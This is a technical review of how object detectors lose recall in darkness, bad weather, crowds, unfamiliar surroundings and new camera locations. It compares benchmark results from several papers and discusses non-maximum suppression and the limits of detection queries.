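For the median detector, recall at night fell by 21% for cars, 42% for people, 55% for trucks and 71% for buses. The rarer a class was in the training data, the more recall it lost, though with four classes this could easily be a coincidence. Size explains the ranking poorly, since buses are larger than cars and lost the most.

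ACDC could support a better test because it pairs each adverse image with a clear daytime image from a second drive along the same route. Anyone who drew bounding boxes on the clear images could measure the detectors' accuracy in Switzerland in good light, and then how much accuracy they lose when only the conditions change.

Comparisons within BDD100K keep the country and collection method the same, and they show much smaller losses. In *BDD100K* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, a detector trained on daytime images had an AP of 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on non-daytime images, a fall of 23%. A detector trained on non-daytime images reached 25.3 on them. Training on non-daytime images thus recovered only 1.7 of the 7.0 points lost. The rest of the gap may exist because those images are harder to read, or because streets and traffic differ at night.

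Bernotas trained on 60,000 BDD100K images from all times of day, and AP fell by only 7% to 15% from day to night, compared with 50% to 63% in the ACDC test. The two results are not directly comparable, because Bernotas averaged over stricter IoU cut-offs and ten classes, including traffic lights and signs, which shine or reflect at night. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the drop in the ACDC test comes from moving to new places and from training without any night images. Bernotas gives no day and night figures for individual classes, so it is unclear whether AP still drops most for buses.

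In that thesis, RT-DETR had the highest AP by day, about 0.02 above the two YOLO models, but its AP also fell the most at night, leaving it level with them.

### Training for conditions that the training images lack

Developers often have no labelled night images from a new site. Two papers from 2025 present methods meant to prepare detectors for darkness and bad weather using only clear daytime images. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari and Guo, 2025) uses a short description of the expected conditions, such as "Night Rainy". The vision-language model CLIP converts the description into a list of numbers, and the method shifts the features of daytime images towards those numbers during training.

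*FOUND* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) altered the training images to make the detector rely more on shape. A Fourier transform splits an image into amplitudes, which mostly carry brightness and texture, and phases, which mostly carry outlines. The method mixed the amplitudes of one daytime image with those of another and left the phases unchanged. It also added a training term that keeps the features of each class close together.

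Both papers used the same benchmark, which has 19,395 clear daytime images for training and whose test sets include 26,158 clear night images. The table gives AP at an IoU cut-off of 0.50, on a scale of 0 to 100. The plain detector is Faster R-CNN without special training.

| Class | Plain, rainy night | Plain, clear night | Wang and colleagues, clear night | Heidari and Guo, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
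| Car | 26.3 | 56.6 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Truck | 15.4 | 38.6 | 43.4 | 43.8 |
| Person | 11.6 | 37.4 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| Bus | 16.8 | 34.7 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| Bicycle | 6.9 | 32.0 | 35.9 | 36.1 |
| Rider | 9.4 | 27.6 | 30.7 | 30.4 |
| Motorcycle | 0.6 | 13.6 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| Mean | 12.4 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 39.5 |

On clear nights, special training raised AP most for motorcycles and buses, by 7 to 10 points, and least for people, cars and riders, by about 3 to 4. The plain detector's mean AP was 48.1 by day and 13.7 points lower at night. The two training methods raised nighttime AP by about 5 points, but they also raised daytime AP, to 53.5 with Wang and colleagues' method and 58.3 with Heidari and Guo's. The gap between day and night therefore did not shrink, and was 14.2 points with the first method and 18.8 with the second.

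Neither paper reports daytime AP by class, so their results can't show which class loses most between day and night. The two plain-detector columns show that when rain was added to darkness, AP fell by 52% for buses, 54% for cars, 69% for people, 78% for bicycles and 96% for motorcycles. Buses lost no more than cars, contrary to the ACDC results, and the smaller road users lost the most. Some of the benchmark's rain is artificial, and the mix of objects may differ between the two test sets, so this ranking is also tentative.

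The benchmark's fog results also differ from those of the ACDC test. The plain detector's mean AP fell by a third, from 48.1 to 32.0, whereas Mahin and colleagues found almost no change. The benchmark's foggy images come partly from other datasets and partly from software that adds fog to clear photographs, so weather is not the only thing that changes in this comparison either.

Altering too many training images can lower AP. The earlier method on which Wang and colleagues built had an AP of 38.5 in fog. AP fell to 33.2 when they mixed the amplitudes of every training image, but reached 38.9 when they altered half of the images and added the term for class features.

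### Door detectors tuned to one building

In *Development and Adaptation of Robotic Vision in the Real-World*, Antonazzi, Luperto and colleagues (2024) show that tuning detectors to a building can affect an indoor robot's door detection more than a change in light does. They trained three detectors to find open and closed doors, using simulated images from a robot's point of view, then tuned them to individual buildings with photographs the robot took by day. Tuning with 15% of a building's photographs required about 80 labelled images and half an hour of work. For the night test, the buildings had only artificial light and some rooms were completely dark. The table shows mAP from 0 to 100, averaged over the three detectors.

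| Test | Not tuned | Tuned with 15% | Tuned with 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms, day | 25 | 63 | 85 |
| Classrooms, night | 26 | 41 | 56 |
| Offices, day | 18 | 65 | 84 |
| Offices, night | 16 | 39 | 61 |
| Offices, people passing by | 13 | 38 | 54 |

The tuned detectors lost 27% to 40% of their mAP at night, which Antonazzi and colleagues attribute to slight overfitting to the daytime conditions. They still performed clearly better in the dark than the untuned detectors did in daylight. The untuned detectors' performance barely changed at night, probably because they found mainly the easy doors even in daylight, so a small relative loss is not always a sign of a good detector.

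Adding night images to the tuning set can also improve detection by day. In a later daylight test in an office corridor, where the robot saw many doors from sharp angles, doing so raised mAP from 48 to 60 for the detectors tuned with 15% of the images. Some of this gain may come simply from having more images. All these averages combine open and closed doors, and the paper charts the contribution of each class separately.

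### Children and people with darker skin

Most driving benchmarks put all pedestrians into one class, so their results can hide differences between groups of pedestrians. Suppose 5% of the pedestrians in a test set are children, and recall for them falls from 0.50 to 0.10 at night while recall for adults stays the same. Recall for the whole class would then fall by only 0.02.

There are physical reasons to expect such differences. At the same distance, a child 1.1 metres tall covers about 40% as much of the image as an adult 1.75 metres tall, so a model can miss the child at a lower noise level. Skin tone changes how much light a face or bare arm reflects, but clothing covers most of a pedestrian and may matter more at a distance.

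*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) compared how well detectors found pedestrians with lighter and darker skin in BDD100K images. The detectors performed worse on people with darker skin, and the time of day did not explain the gap. Those detectors are now out of date, so the result is a reason to test current models but a weak basis for estimating their errors. A useful test would label age group and skin tone separately and compare miss rates by day and at night for people of similar size in the image. Otherwise, a difference in distance or clothing could look like an effect of age or skin tone.

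## How crowded scenes lead to missed and merged objects

Even in perfect daylight, a detector can miss pedestrians because they stand close together. People in a crowd hide parts of one another, so the detector has less of each person to recognise. Many detectors also delete some correct bounding boxes because they treat heavily overlapping boxes as duplicates of the same person.

### What makes a scene dense

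Density combines the number of objects per image, the overlap between them and their size in pixels, so scenes with the same number of objects can differ greatly in difficulty. Twenty people spread across a square may not overlap at all, while twenty people in a queue seen from the front largely hide one another. If the camera is 100 metres from the queue, each person also covers few pixels.

A common measure of overlap is the number of pairs of objects whose boxes have an IoU above 0.5. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Domain Generalization in Object Detection*, give these averages for six datasets:

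| Dataset | Content | Objects per image | Overlapping pairs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdHuman | crowds, from web searches | 22.64 | 2.40 |
| EuroCity Persons | European streets | 11.65 | 0.63 |
| COCO | everyday photographs | 9.34 | 0.015 |
| CityPersons | streets, mainly German | 6.47 | 0.32 |
| WiderPedestrian | mostly non-traffic scenes | 6.05 | 0.09 |
| Caltech | American city driving | 4.92 | 0.08 |

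CityPersons and WiderPedestrian have nearly the same number of people per image, but CityPersons has more than three times as many overlapping pairs. COCO has more objects per image than either, with hardly any overlap. The averages also depend on which images and labels a researcher counts. *CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the dataset of the same name, reports only 0.32 people per image for Caltech.

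Results from *WasteBench* suggest that the number of objects in an image predicts errors poorly on its own. *WasteBench* sorts the test images of each dataset into thirds by number of labelled objects. On a sorting-plant dataset with 16.6 objects per image, recall fell only from 0.96 in the sparsest third to 0.92 in the densest. On drone photographs with 4.8 objects per image, it fell from 0.89 to 0.62. Recall fell most on street litter, from 0.70 to 0.26. In that dataset, recall was also 0.71 for the largest third of objects and 0.26 for the smallest, so part of the density effect may be an effect of object size. In another sorting plant, recall rose with density, from 0.74 to 0.95, because many of the images counted as sparse showed bins full of unlabelled waste.

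### How a detector deletes a real person

Faster R-CNN and most versions of YOLO tend to draw several boxes around each object. They then use a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression to keep only one. Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Object Detection With One Line of Code*, describe the procedure, which runs separately for each class:

1. Find the box with the highest score and move it to the final output.
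2. Delete every remaining box whose IoU with that box exceeds a fixed limit.
3. Repeat with the boxes that are left until there are none.

The deletion rule treats two boxes as the same object when their overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), exceeds a limit. Suppose two people have boxes of equal size, with one shifted sideways by a quarter of a box width. The boxes share 0.75 of a width and together cover 1.25, so their IoU is 0.60. With a limit of 0.5, the detector deletes the lower-scoring box and misses that person. If the shift is half a width, the IoU is 0.50 / 1.50, or 0.33, and the detector keeps both boxes.

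If two people's boxes are the same size and offset horizontally by *s* box widths, their IoU is (1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*). Non-maximum suppression with an IoU threshold of 0.5 therefore deletes one of the two detections when the offset is less than a third of a box width.

Shao and colleagues counted the pairs of people whose boxes overlap above each IoU level, and these counts can be used to estimate how many people the rule can delete. If every box were perfect, each deleted person would form at least one pair above the rule's IoU threshold with a person the detector kept, so the number of such pairs divided by the number of people is an upper bound on the share of people deleted.

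| IoU limit | Deletes one of two equal boxes closer than | Pairs above the limit per CrowdHuman image | Largest share deleted, CrowdHuman | Largest share deleted, CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54% of a width | 9.02 | 40% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 33% of a width | 2.40 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 18% of a width | 0.33 | 1% | 1% |

A detector's real boxes are less precise, so it can lose more objects. Raising the overlap limit reduces these losses but leaves more duplicate boxes. When Bodla and colleagues raised the limit from 0.5 to 0.8 on everyday photographs, AP at an IoU cut-off of 0.50 fell from 0.52 to 0.43. A limit that developers choose on sparse images can thus be too strict for a crowd.

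Bodla and colleagues proposed a softer rule that lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. One version multiplies the score by one minus the IoU. If the person in the example had a score of 0.80, this version would lower it to 0.32, and a confidence threshold of 0.50 would still remove the person. Another version raised one detector's recall on COCO from 0.44 to 0.52 with up to 100 detections allowed per image, but raised its AP only from 31.1 to 32.4.

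Detectors can also merge people before suppression begins. According to Shao and colleagues, a detector may treat a crowd as a single object or shift one person's box onto a neighbour. If it draws one box around both people in the first example, that box is 1.25 widths wide and has an IoU of 0.80 with each person's true box. The evaluation therefore counts one correct detection and one miss. If the merged box has the highest score, suppression also deletes any separate boxes for the two people. A system that counts passengers would then report one person too few.

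### Detectors with a fixed number of predictions

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, which does not need suppression. DETR has a fixed number of "object queries", which *MDETR* (2021) describes as slots for the model to fill with objects. Training matches each labelled object to one slot and teaches the remaining slots to output "no object". The model thus learns to report each object once, and no rule forces it to drop one of two overlapping people.

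It can still produce some duplicates. *Order Matters* (2026) added suppression to several detectors of this kind on CrowdHuman, but this made little difference to AP. A limit of 0.7 removed real people and lowered AP by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while limits of 0.8 and 0.9 typically raised it by 0.1 to 0.2.

The model cannot report more objects than it has slots, and the original DETR had 100. To test it near this limit, its developers copied one object onto a 10-by-10 grid and hid different numbers of the copies. The model found every copy when up to 50 were visible, but only about 30 on average when all 100 were. It therefore began to miss objects well before it ran out of slots. The developers suggest this happened because the grids were too unlike the training images, which rarely contained many objects of a single class.

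Newer models have more slots. *RF-DETR* (2025) uses 300, the usual number for fast detectors of this type, and its smallest version lost little accuracy when the 100 lowest-scoring slots were removed. *Dynamic Query as Budgeting for Tiny Object Detection* (2026) gives 300 to 900 as the typical range and says this may be too few for rare crowded scenes. In *Training Strategies for Vision Transformers for Object Detection* (2023), reducing the number from 400 to 300 lowered AP from 64.8 to 61.5 for pedestrians and from 70.0 to 66.7 for vehicles. Using more than 400 brought no clear gain.

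A limit on the number of detections can also cause a system to miss objects of one class because another class is crowded. *GRAIN* (2026) describes how abundant, crowded classes can push rare ones out of the final list when a system combines detections from several crops of an image. For example, if a system keeps the 300 highest-scoring boxes and a station concourse produces 320 confident boxes for people, the system drops a suitcase with a lower score even though nothing hides it.

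### Which classes lose most

Non-maximum suppression usually runs separately for each class, so a bus's box cannot delete a pedestrian's. It mainly harms classes whose members gather in groups, such as people, sheep or parked bicycles. On COCO, Bodla and colleagues' Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, raised AP by 3 to 6 points for herd animals such as zebras, giraffes and elephants, but hardly at all for toasters and hair driers.

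Their results on a smaller dataset fit this explanation less well. With the same detector design, AP rose by 3.1 points for people, the largest gain of the 20 classes, but by only 0.5 for sheep, the smallest. AP for cats, which seldom appear in groups, rose by 2.7. The softer rule also preserves better-placed boxes around single objects, so its gains only roughly indicate how many neighbours the strict rule deletes.

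Occlusion, in which one object hides part of another, can happen between objects of different classes, and it mainly harms the detection of small objects behind large ones. Suppose a car 1.5 metres high stands directly in front of a pedestrian 1.75 metres tall, with the camera at a similar height and some distance away. Only about the top 14% of the pedestrian is visible, and a child 1.1 metres tall would be completely hidden. If the pedestrian, who is half a metre wide, stands in front of the car instead, they hide only about 28% of its 1.8-metre width.

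*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight pedestrian detectors, including recent YOLOv12 models, and found that occlusion consistently raised miss rates. Benchmarks can understate the problem because they leave out the most hidden people. Zhang and colleagues, for example, score only people who are at least 20% visible, which would exclude a pedestrian almost entirely hidden behind a car. Much of the evidence on crowds covers only people, so the expected error ranking of other classes is based largely on geometry.

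### A 2022 test of moving between sparse and dense scenes

Zhang and colleagues tested how detectors perform when crowding differs between training and use. They treated CrowdHuman and EuroCity Persons, which average more than 10 people per image, as dense, and CityPersons, Caltech and WiderPedestrian as sparse. They trained detectors on each group and tested them on the other.

Their measure is the log-average miss rate, where lower is better. Evaluators vary the confidence threshold so that the detector produces between 0.01 and 1 false detections per image, record the miss rate at points across that range and take the geometric mean. For example, miss rates of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.25 at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 false detections per image give 0.39. The limit on false detections is the same for an image with 5 people as for one with 22, and duplicate detections reach it faster in a crowd. The measure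 is therefore better for comparing detectors on one dataset than for comparing datasets.

The table compares Faster R-CNN with CrowdDet, a detector for crowds that can predict several people from one candidate region. "Mostly visible" means at least 65% visible, and "heavily hidden" means 20% to 65% visible. Both groups include only people at least 50 pixels tall.

| Training and test | Test set | CrowdDet, mostly visible | Faster R-CNN, mostly visible | CrowdDet, heavily hidden | Faster R-CNN, heavily hidden |
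|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse to dense | CrowdHuman | 0.491 | 0.508 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Sparse to dense | EuroCity Persons | 0.211 | 0.249 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Dense to sparse | CityPersons | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.517 | 0.497 |
| Dense to sparse | Caltech | 0.263 | 0.217 | 0.672 | 0.638 |

CrowdDet did worse on the sparse test sets and better on the dense ones, except for a tie on heavily occluded people in CrowdHuman. Heavy occlusion mattered far more than the choice of detector. It raised Faster R-CNN's miss rate from 0.221 to 0.497 on CityPersons and from 0.508 to 0.864 on CrowdHuman.

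The reversal suggests that designing a detector for crowds helps in dense scenes and hurts in sparse ones, but other results in the paper make this less certain. CrowdDet's advantage was larger on EuroCity Persons than on CrowdHuman, even though CrowdHuman has twice as many people per image. IterDet, which is also designed for crowds, did worse than Faster R-CNN in both directions, scoring 0.614 on CrowdHuman.

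Zhang and colleagues also trained the detectors on EuroCity Persons instead of WiderPedestrian, keeping the other two datasets. CrowdDet then had a higher miss rate than Faster R-CNN on CrowdHuman as well (0.676 versus 0.645). Both rates were much higher than with WiderPedestrian, although the training images were denser. Something besides density, such as the scenery or people's poses, must have affected the results.

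### Current detectors in crowds

The detectors in the 2022 experiment are now dated, but newer ones still miss many people in crowds. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared small and medium-sized detectors, including a new one of the same name, on CrowdHuman and CityPersons. The table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | Designed to use suppression | CrowdHuman recall | CrowdHuman precision | CityPersons recall |
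|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | yes | 0.680 | 0.846 | 0.514 |
| YOLOv12n | yes | 0.674 | 0.847 | 0.516 |
| DensePed-Lite | yes | 0.713 | 0.858 | 0.529 |
| YOLO26n | no | 0.671 | 0.814 | 0.496 |
| D-FINE-N | no | 0.682 | 0.850 | 0.521 |
| RT-DETR-R18 | no | 0.704 | 0.851 | 0.534 |

These detectors missed 29% to 33% of the people in CrowdHuman, and those without suppression did no better as a group, so deleted boxes are unlikely to be the main cause. Occlusion is a more plausible cause, since Shao and colleagues' figures imply that about 38% of the people in CrowdHuman are more than 70% hidden. Low scores also contribute. AP at an IoU cut-off of 0.50 was 77% to 81%, and AP cannot exceed a detector's highest recall, so at least that share of people had a matching box at some score threshold.

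Recall was lower on CityPersons, even though its scenes are much less crowded. The small size of pedestrians in the resized images may be part of the reason. CityPersons images are 2,048 pixels wide, and shrinking them to the detectors' input width of 640 pixels reduces a pedestrian's height from 80 pixels to 25. CityPersons also has only a fifth as many training images.

Synthetic images can isolate the effect of density better because researchers control what they contain. *DefocusTrackerAI* (2026) tested detectors on synthetic images of blurred particles, of the kind used in fluid experiments. For the smallest particles, recall fell from about 90% at low density to 66% at a density of 0.2 on the paper's scale and 32% to 45% at 0.5. Overlap increased along with the number of particles, so even this test does not separate their effects.

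The choice of measure can hide or exaggerate the effect of crowding. *Why Domain Matters* (Wille, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLO26n on underwater photographs of four kinds of sea animal. Recall was 0.81 in crowded images and 0.74 in sparse ones, yet the crowded images had more misses per object. The two results may conflict because summary recall usually gives each class equal weight, so a rare class such as scallops can shift it considerably. The definition of crowding also depends partly on object size. An image counted as crowded if it had at least 12 objects, if its boxes overlapped enough, or if objects covered more than 40% of it, so a close-up of one starfish could qualify.

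*Face Density as a Proxy for Data Complexity* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) used equal numbers of images for every count from 1 to 18 faces. The counting errors of three ready-made detectors rose with the number of faces, but this does not by itself show that each face became harder to find. A detector that misses 10% of faces at every count is off by an average of 0.1 on images with one face and 1.8 on images with 18. A separate counting model, trained on the full range, was off by 1.7 faces on images with 1 to 6 faces (49% of the average count) and by 3.1 on images with 13 to 18 (20%).

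Their test of a change in density is more convincing. A model trained to count only 1 to 9 faces was off by about 1.7 faces on images in that range and 7.7 on images with 10 to 18. On images with 18 faces, its average count was about 6, below the training maximum of 9. This model estimated a total directly instead of drawing boxes, so a detector might fail less severely.

In *HAJJv2-CrowdCount*, AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues (2026) counted the visible people in 167 video frames from the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, and ran three models on them without any training on such footage. YOLO-World, a detector that finds whatever a text prompt names, was off by 30 people on average in frames with fewer than 100, by 100 in frames with 100 to 300, and by 305 in frames with 300 to 1,000. In one video with about 1,700 people per frame, it found almost nobody. A detector limited to 300 predictions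 could find at most 18% of that crowd.

SAM3Count, which outlines each person instead of drawing a box, merged neighbours into single outlines and did equally badly in the densest frames. A third model, APGCC, which marks heads with points, was off by 115 people in frames with 300 to 1,000 people, far less than the other two. But across all frames except those from the extreme video, it reported twice as many people as there were. The annotators left out heavily hidden people, so those people don't explain the undercounts. Steep camera angles and near-identical white clothing probably also contributed to the errors.

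With the extreme video excluded, the counts from YOLO-World and SAM3Count tended to fall as the crowd grew, and their correlations with the true count were −0.64 and −0.89. An operator who sees only the model's output could therefore mistake a dangerously dense crowd for a quiet scene.

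## How familiar and unfamiliar surroundings affect detection

A detector can also miss an object that is well lit, fully visible and alone in the image, because the object is in an unusual place. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example from a commercial image-recognition service. The service labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

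A change in surroundings differs from label shift because the class frequencies can stay the same. Suppose a bus company moves its buses from city streets to a grassy field. The images may contain as many buses as before, in the same light, but the pixels around each bus differ. If *o* stands for the pixels of an object and *c* for its surroundings, then *p*(*o* | *y*) stays the same for each class *y*, but *p*(*c* | *y*) changes. The detector's output depends on both *o* and *c*, so its recall can change.

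### Why a detector learns the surroundings

Older detectors moved a small window across the image and classified each window separately. As Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017) explain in *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, neurons in the deeper layers of a neural network receive input from larger and larger areas of the image, and eventually from all of it. Training strengthens any pattern that lowers the error on the training images, wherever in the image it lies, so if nearly all the buses in those images stand on asphalt, the network learns to treat asphalt as evidence of a bus.

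Surroundings help identify an object as long as the link between the two holds. Suppose a blurred shape looks as much like a cow as a boulder. It has a 90% chance of being a cow on pastures with nine cows for every boulder, but only a 1% chance on beaches with 99 boulders for every cow. A detector that has learned these ratios makes fewer mistakes on similar pastures and beaches than one that ignores the scenery, but it will miss cows if a farmer starts grazing cattle on a beach.

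*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) tested vision-language models on photographs into which researchers had inserted objects that suited the scene to varying degrees. A suitable scene helped the models identify the object, even when noise covered it, while an unsuitable scene interfered. Detectors probably depend more on the surroundings when an object is small, dim or partly hidden.

Familiar surroundings can cause false detections too. *ORIC* (2025) found that vision-language models overlooked objects in unexpected settings and reported objects that fit the scene but were not there. In one office image, GPT-5 recognised a computer mouse but not a train. These models answer questions about images, so their errors are only indirect evidence about detectors.

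The benefit of context to detectors varies by class. Barnea and Ben-Shahar collected results from 12 papers that added explicit reasoning about context to a detector. Most of the methods brought clear gains for bottles, horses, planes, trains and cats, but for most classes, most of the methods gained less than 2 AP points. Context can help reject a false detection on background or a wrong class label. It rarely helps with badly placed boxes, because a box around half a horse lies in the same meadow as a box around the whole animal.

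### A measure of how well an object fits a scene

To vary surroundings systematically, Zlotnikov and colleagues needed a number for how strongly an object class and a type of scene go together. In *ContextShift*, their benchmark from June 2026, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log₂ [ P(object, scene) / (P(object) × P(scene)) ] / −log₂ P(object, scene)

P(object, scene) is the share of all images that both show this type of scene and contain the object. The fraction in square brackets divides this share by the share expected by chance. If object and scene are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and NPMI is 0. Dividing by −log₂ P(object, scene) keeps NPMI between −1, for pairs that never occur together, and 1, for pairs that always do.

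For example, suppose 1% of images contain a horse and 1% show a stable. Chance alone would put both in 0.01% of images. If 0.5% of images show both, NPMI is log₂ 50 / log₂ 200, or 0.74. If only 0.001% show both, a tenth of the chance level, NPMI is −0.20. Even quite unusual pairs therefore score only a little below zero.

Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated these shares from about 1.8 million photographs in Places365, which is sorted into 365 types of scene. They used the detector YOLO-World to identify which of the 80 COCO classes each photograph contained. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with zen gardens.

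The measure is based only on how often things occur together, so an unrealistic image of a pizza hovering above a pizzeria's roof scores as high as one of a pizza on a table. The counts come from a detector, YOLO-World, that may miss objects in odd places, which would make odd pairings seem rarer than they are. Scores computed from the five tested detectors' own output correlated with the YOLO-World scores at 0.68 to 0.78, but all these detectors could share the same bias.

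### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

For the main test, Zlotnikov and colleagues took 1,079 COCO photographs with a single labelled object from one of 30 classes, mostly vehicles, animals and household items. They cut out each object and pasted it onto 30 natural backgrounds that ranged from poor to good fits for the object. They also trimmed and softened the object's edges and adjusted its brightness by up to 15% to match the new background. The table compares results on these edited images with those on the original photographs, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

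| Detector | AP kept | Misses per image | False detections per image | All detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | 87% | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | 78% | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26M | 93% | +159% | −48% | −36% |

False detections fell partly because Zlotnikov and colleagues chose only backgrounds without detectable objects, whereas the original photographs may contain other things that trigger false boxes. The drop therefore does not show that the detectors became less prone to false detections. For the same reason, the test provides little evidence of how often a familiar scene leads a detector to report an absent object.

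The increase in misses depends heavily on the choice of backgrounds. The averages in the table weight each stretch of the NPMI scale by its width, so rare, extreme pairings strongly affect them. In one control, Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted backgrounds by spelling similarity between text descriptions, which is effectively random, and misses still rose by 40% to 126%. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from replacing the background at all.

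In a second control, Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted backgrounds by how often object and scene occur together in COCO captions. Misses rose by 19% and 23% for two detectors but fell by 2% to 15% for the other three. The researchers conclude that the detectors' losses do not depend on how one defines compatibility, but this control suggests that misses do.

Busy backgrounds may matter as much as unfamiliar ones. When Zlotnikov and colleagues removed all helpful surroundings by replacing the background with a plain colour, misses rose by only 13% on average. That test used a larger set of images, many with several objects, so the percentages are not directly comparable. *ObjectCompose* (2024), which used an image generator to create new backgrounds, also found that models' errors often came from complex background patterns. A patterned background can hide an object's outline whether or not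 the object belongs there, and NPMI does not measure this.

When an object is pasted into a new scene, the pasting itself could also cause misses. Zlotnikov and colleagues compared five versions of the pasted images, from a raw cut-out to strong blending, and found the same general pattern in each, so visible edges are unlikely to be the main cause. However, in all five versions the object can have the wrong size, perspective or direction of light for the scene.

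### Why a lower threshold recovers only part of the loss

To separate misses caused by low scores from those caused by missing boxes, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted the objects that had at least one candidate, meaning a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a score of at least 0.01. They used one random object per photograph and sorted the results into fifths by NPMI. The changes are again relative to the original photographs and averaged over the detectors.

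| Fit between object and new background | NPMI | Objects with a candidate | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least compatible fifth | −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second fifth | −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle fifth | −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth fifth | −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Most compatible fifth | 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Suppose 950 of 1,000 objects have a candidate in the original photographs. If that number fell by 22.5% on the least compatible backgrounds, 736 would remain. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.01 would recover any of these that score between the two values, but not the 214 that no longer have a candidate. When Zlotnikov and colleagues lowered the threshold step by step, some of the lost recall returned, but a substantial gap remained even with the threshold near zero.

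The table exaggerates the contrast between missing boxes and low scores because its score column covers only objects that had a candidate both before and after the change. An object whose score fell from 0.40 to 0.005 therefore counts as a lost candidate and does not lower the average score. Whether such an object has no box or a very low score makes little difference to a user, since a threshold below 0.01 would let through far too many false detections.

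### Unaltered photographs

Zlotnikov and colleagues also analysed 4,952 unaltered COCO photographs to check that the pattern was not just a product of pasting. A scene classifier assigned each photograph to a Places365 category, which gave 36,335 object-scene pairs. They sorted these pairs into fifths by NPMI, and all five detectors did best in the middle fifth. Compared with that fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower and misses were 29% to 66% higher in the least typical fifth. In the most typical fifth, AP was 6% to 14% lower and misses were 8% to 23% higher.

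Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar scenes give a detector too few cues. For very typical scenes, they argue that the detector has learned a narrow range of lighting, sizes and arrangements, and that a pasted object may fall outside it. The second explanation fits the unaltered photographs poorly, because nothing was pasted into them, and a horse photographed in a real stable usually has the lighting and size expected there.

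A difference in class mix could produce the same pattern. A class that appears in almost every type of scene has an NPMI near zero, so people probably make up much of the middle fifth. Books are typical of libraries and bookshops, so they probably fall mostly in the top fifth. Suppose a detector misses 20% of people and 50% of books, whatever the surroundings. It would miss 26% of objects in a group with four people for every book, and 35% in a group with equal numbers. The second rate is 35% higher than the first, which is a larger difference than the one measured between the middle and top fifths.

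Object size and crowding could also contribute, since books on a shelf are small and close together. In the least typical fifth, scene classifier errors could contribute too. A dark or cluttered photograph is more likely to get the wrong scene label, which can make its objects seem out of place, and its objects are also harder to detect. Comparing objects of the same class, with similar size and crowding, across the fifths would test these alternatives.

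The pasting experiment is less open to these objections because it compares each object with itself. It gives fairly strong evidence that unfamiliar surroundings cause misses, but the evidence that very typical surroundings do so is weak. The paper gives no results for individual classes, so it is unclear which are most affected.

### Wildlife cameras in new locations

Wildlife cameras provide older evidence from real moves between places. Each camera stays in one spot, so its images share nearly the same background. Beery and colleagues trained models on images from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested them there and at nine others in the region. The error in naming the animal rose from 19% at the familiar locations to 41% at the new ones. The two test sets had a similar mix of species, so label shift probably doesn't explain the increase.

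Cropping the images to the animal reduced the error to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. Scenery therefore seems to matter, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the error was still more than twice as high at new locations. The locations also differed in camera type and viewing angle. Detection carried over to new locations better than species identification did. The detectors' mAP fell only from about 77 at familiar locations to 71 at new ones, and the gap nearly vanished when Beery and colleagues used the most confident detection from each burst of images.

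Later studies have reported larger losses, often when several conditions changed at once. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes an earlier test on Canadian park images in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. In *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026), a model trained on African images was 84.8% accurate on images from Africa and 16.2% accurate on American images. The species also differed between the continents, so background alone cannot explain the drop.

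Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SatoyamaCT*, studied cropped animal images from three regions of Japan. All four models they compared were 16 to 27 points less accurate in Wakayama than the average of the other two regions. The mix of species differed between regions, and some models labelled hares, boars and raccoon dogs as sika deer, a common species there, with scores of 0.97 or more. Accuracy also varied within Wakayama, from 0.66 at one woodland camera position to 0.47 in a field. Two human annotators agreed least often on the field images, so some of that difference may be because those images are hard for anyone to identify.

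Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 studies of wildlife-camera models and found that performance fell by 6 to nearly 70 points on data unlike the training data. Alsini attributes much of the loss to models learning the fixed scenery behind the animals. In one reviewed study, accuracy rose from 57% to 95% when researchers isolated the animal from the background.

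### Training on more varied surroundings

Zlotnikov and colleagues tried to weaken the link between objects and surroundings during training. They retrained versions of YOLO26M on 118,000 COCO images plus about 11,000 altered ones, using a different type of alteration for each version. On 990 unaltered photographs, AP rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904, and misses fell by 9% to 22%. AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1 for every version in the paper's results, so the two gains are not independent. The retrained detectors also produced 22% to 36% more boxes per image, and the paper does not show how many of these were false.

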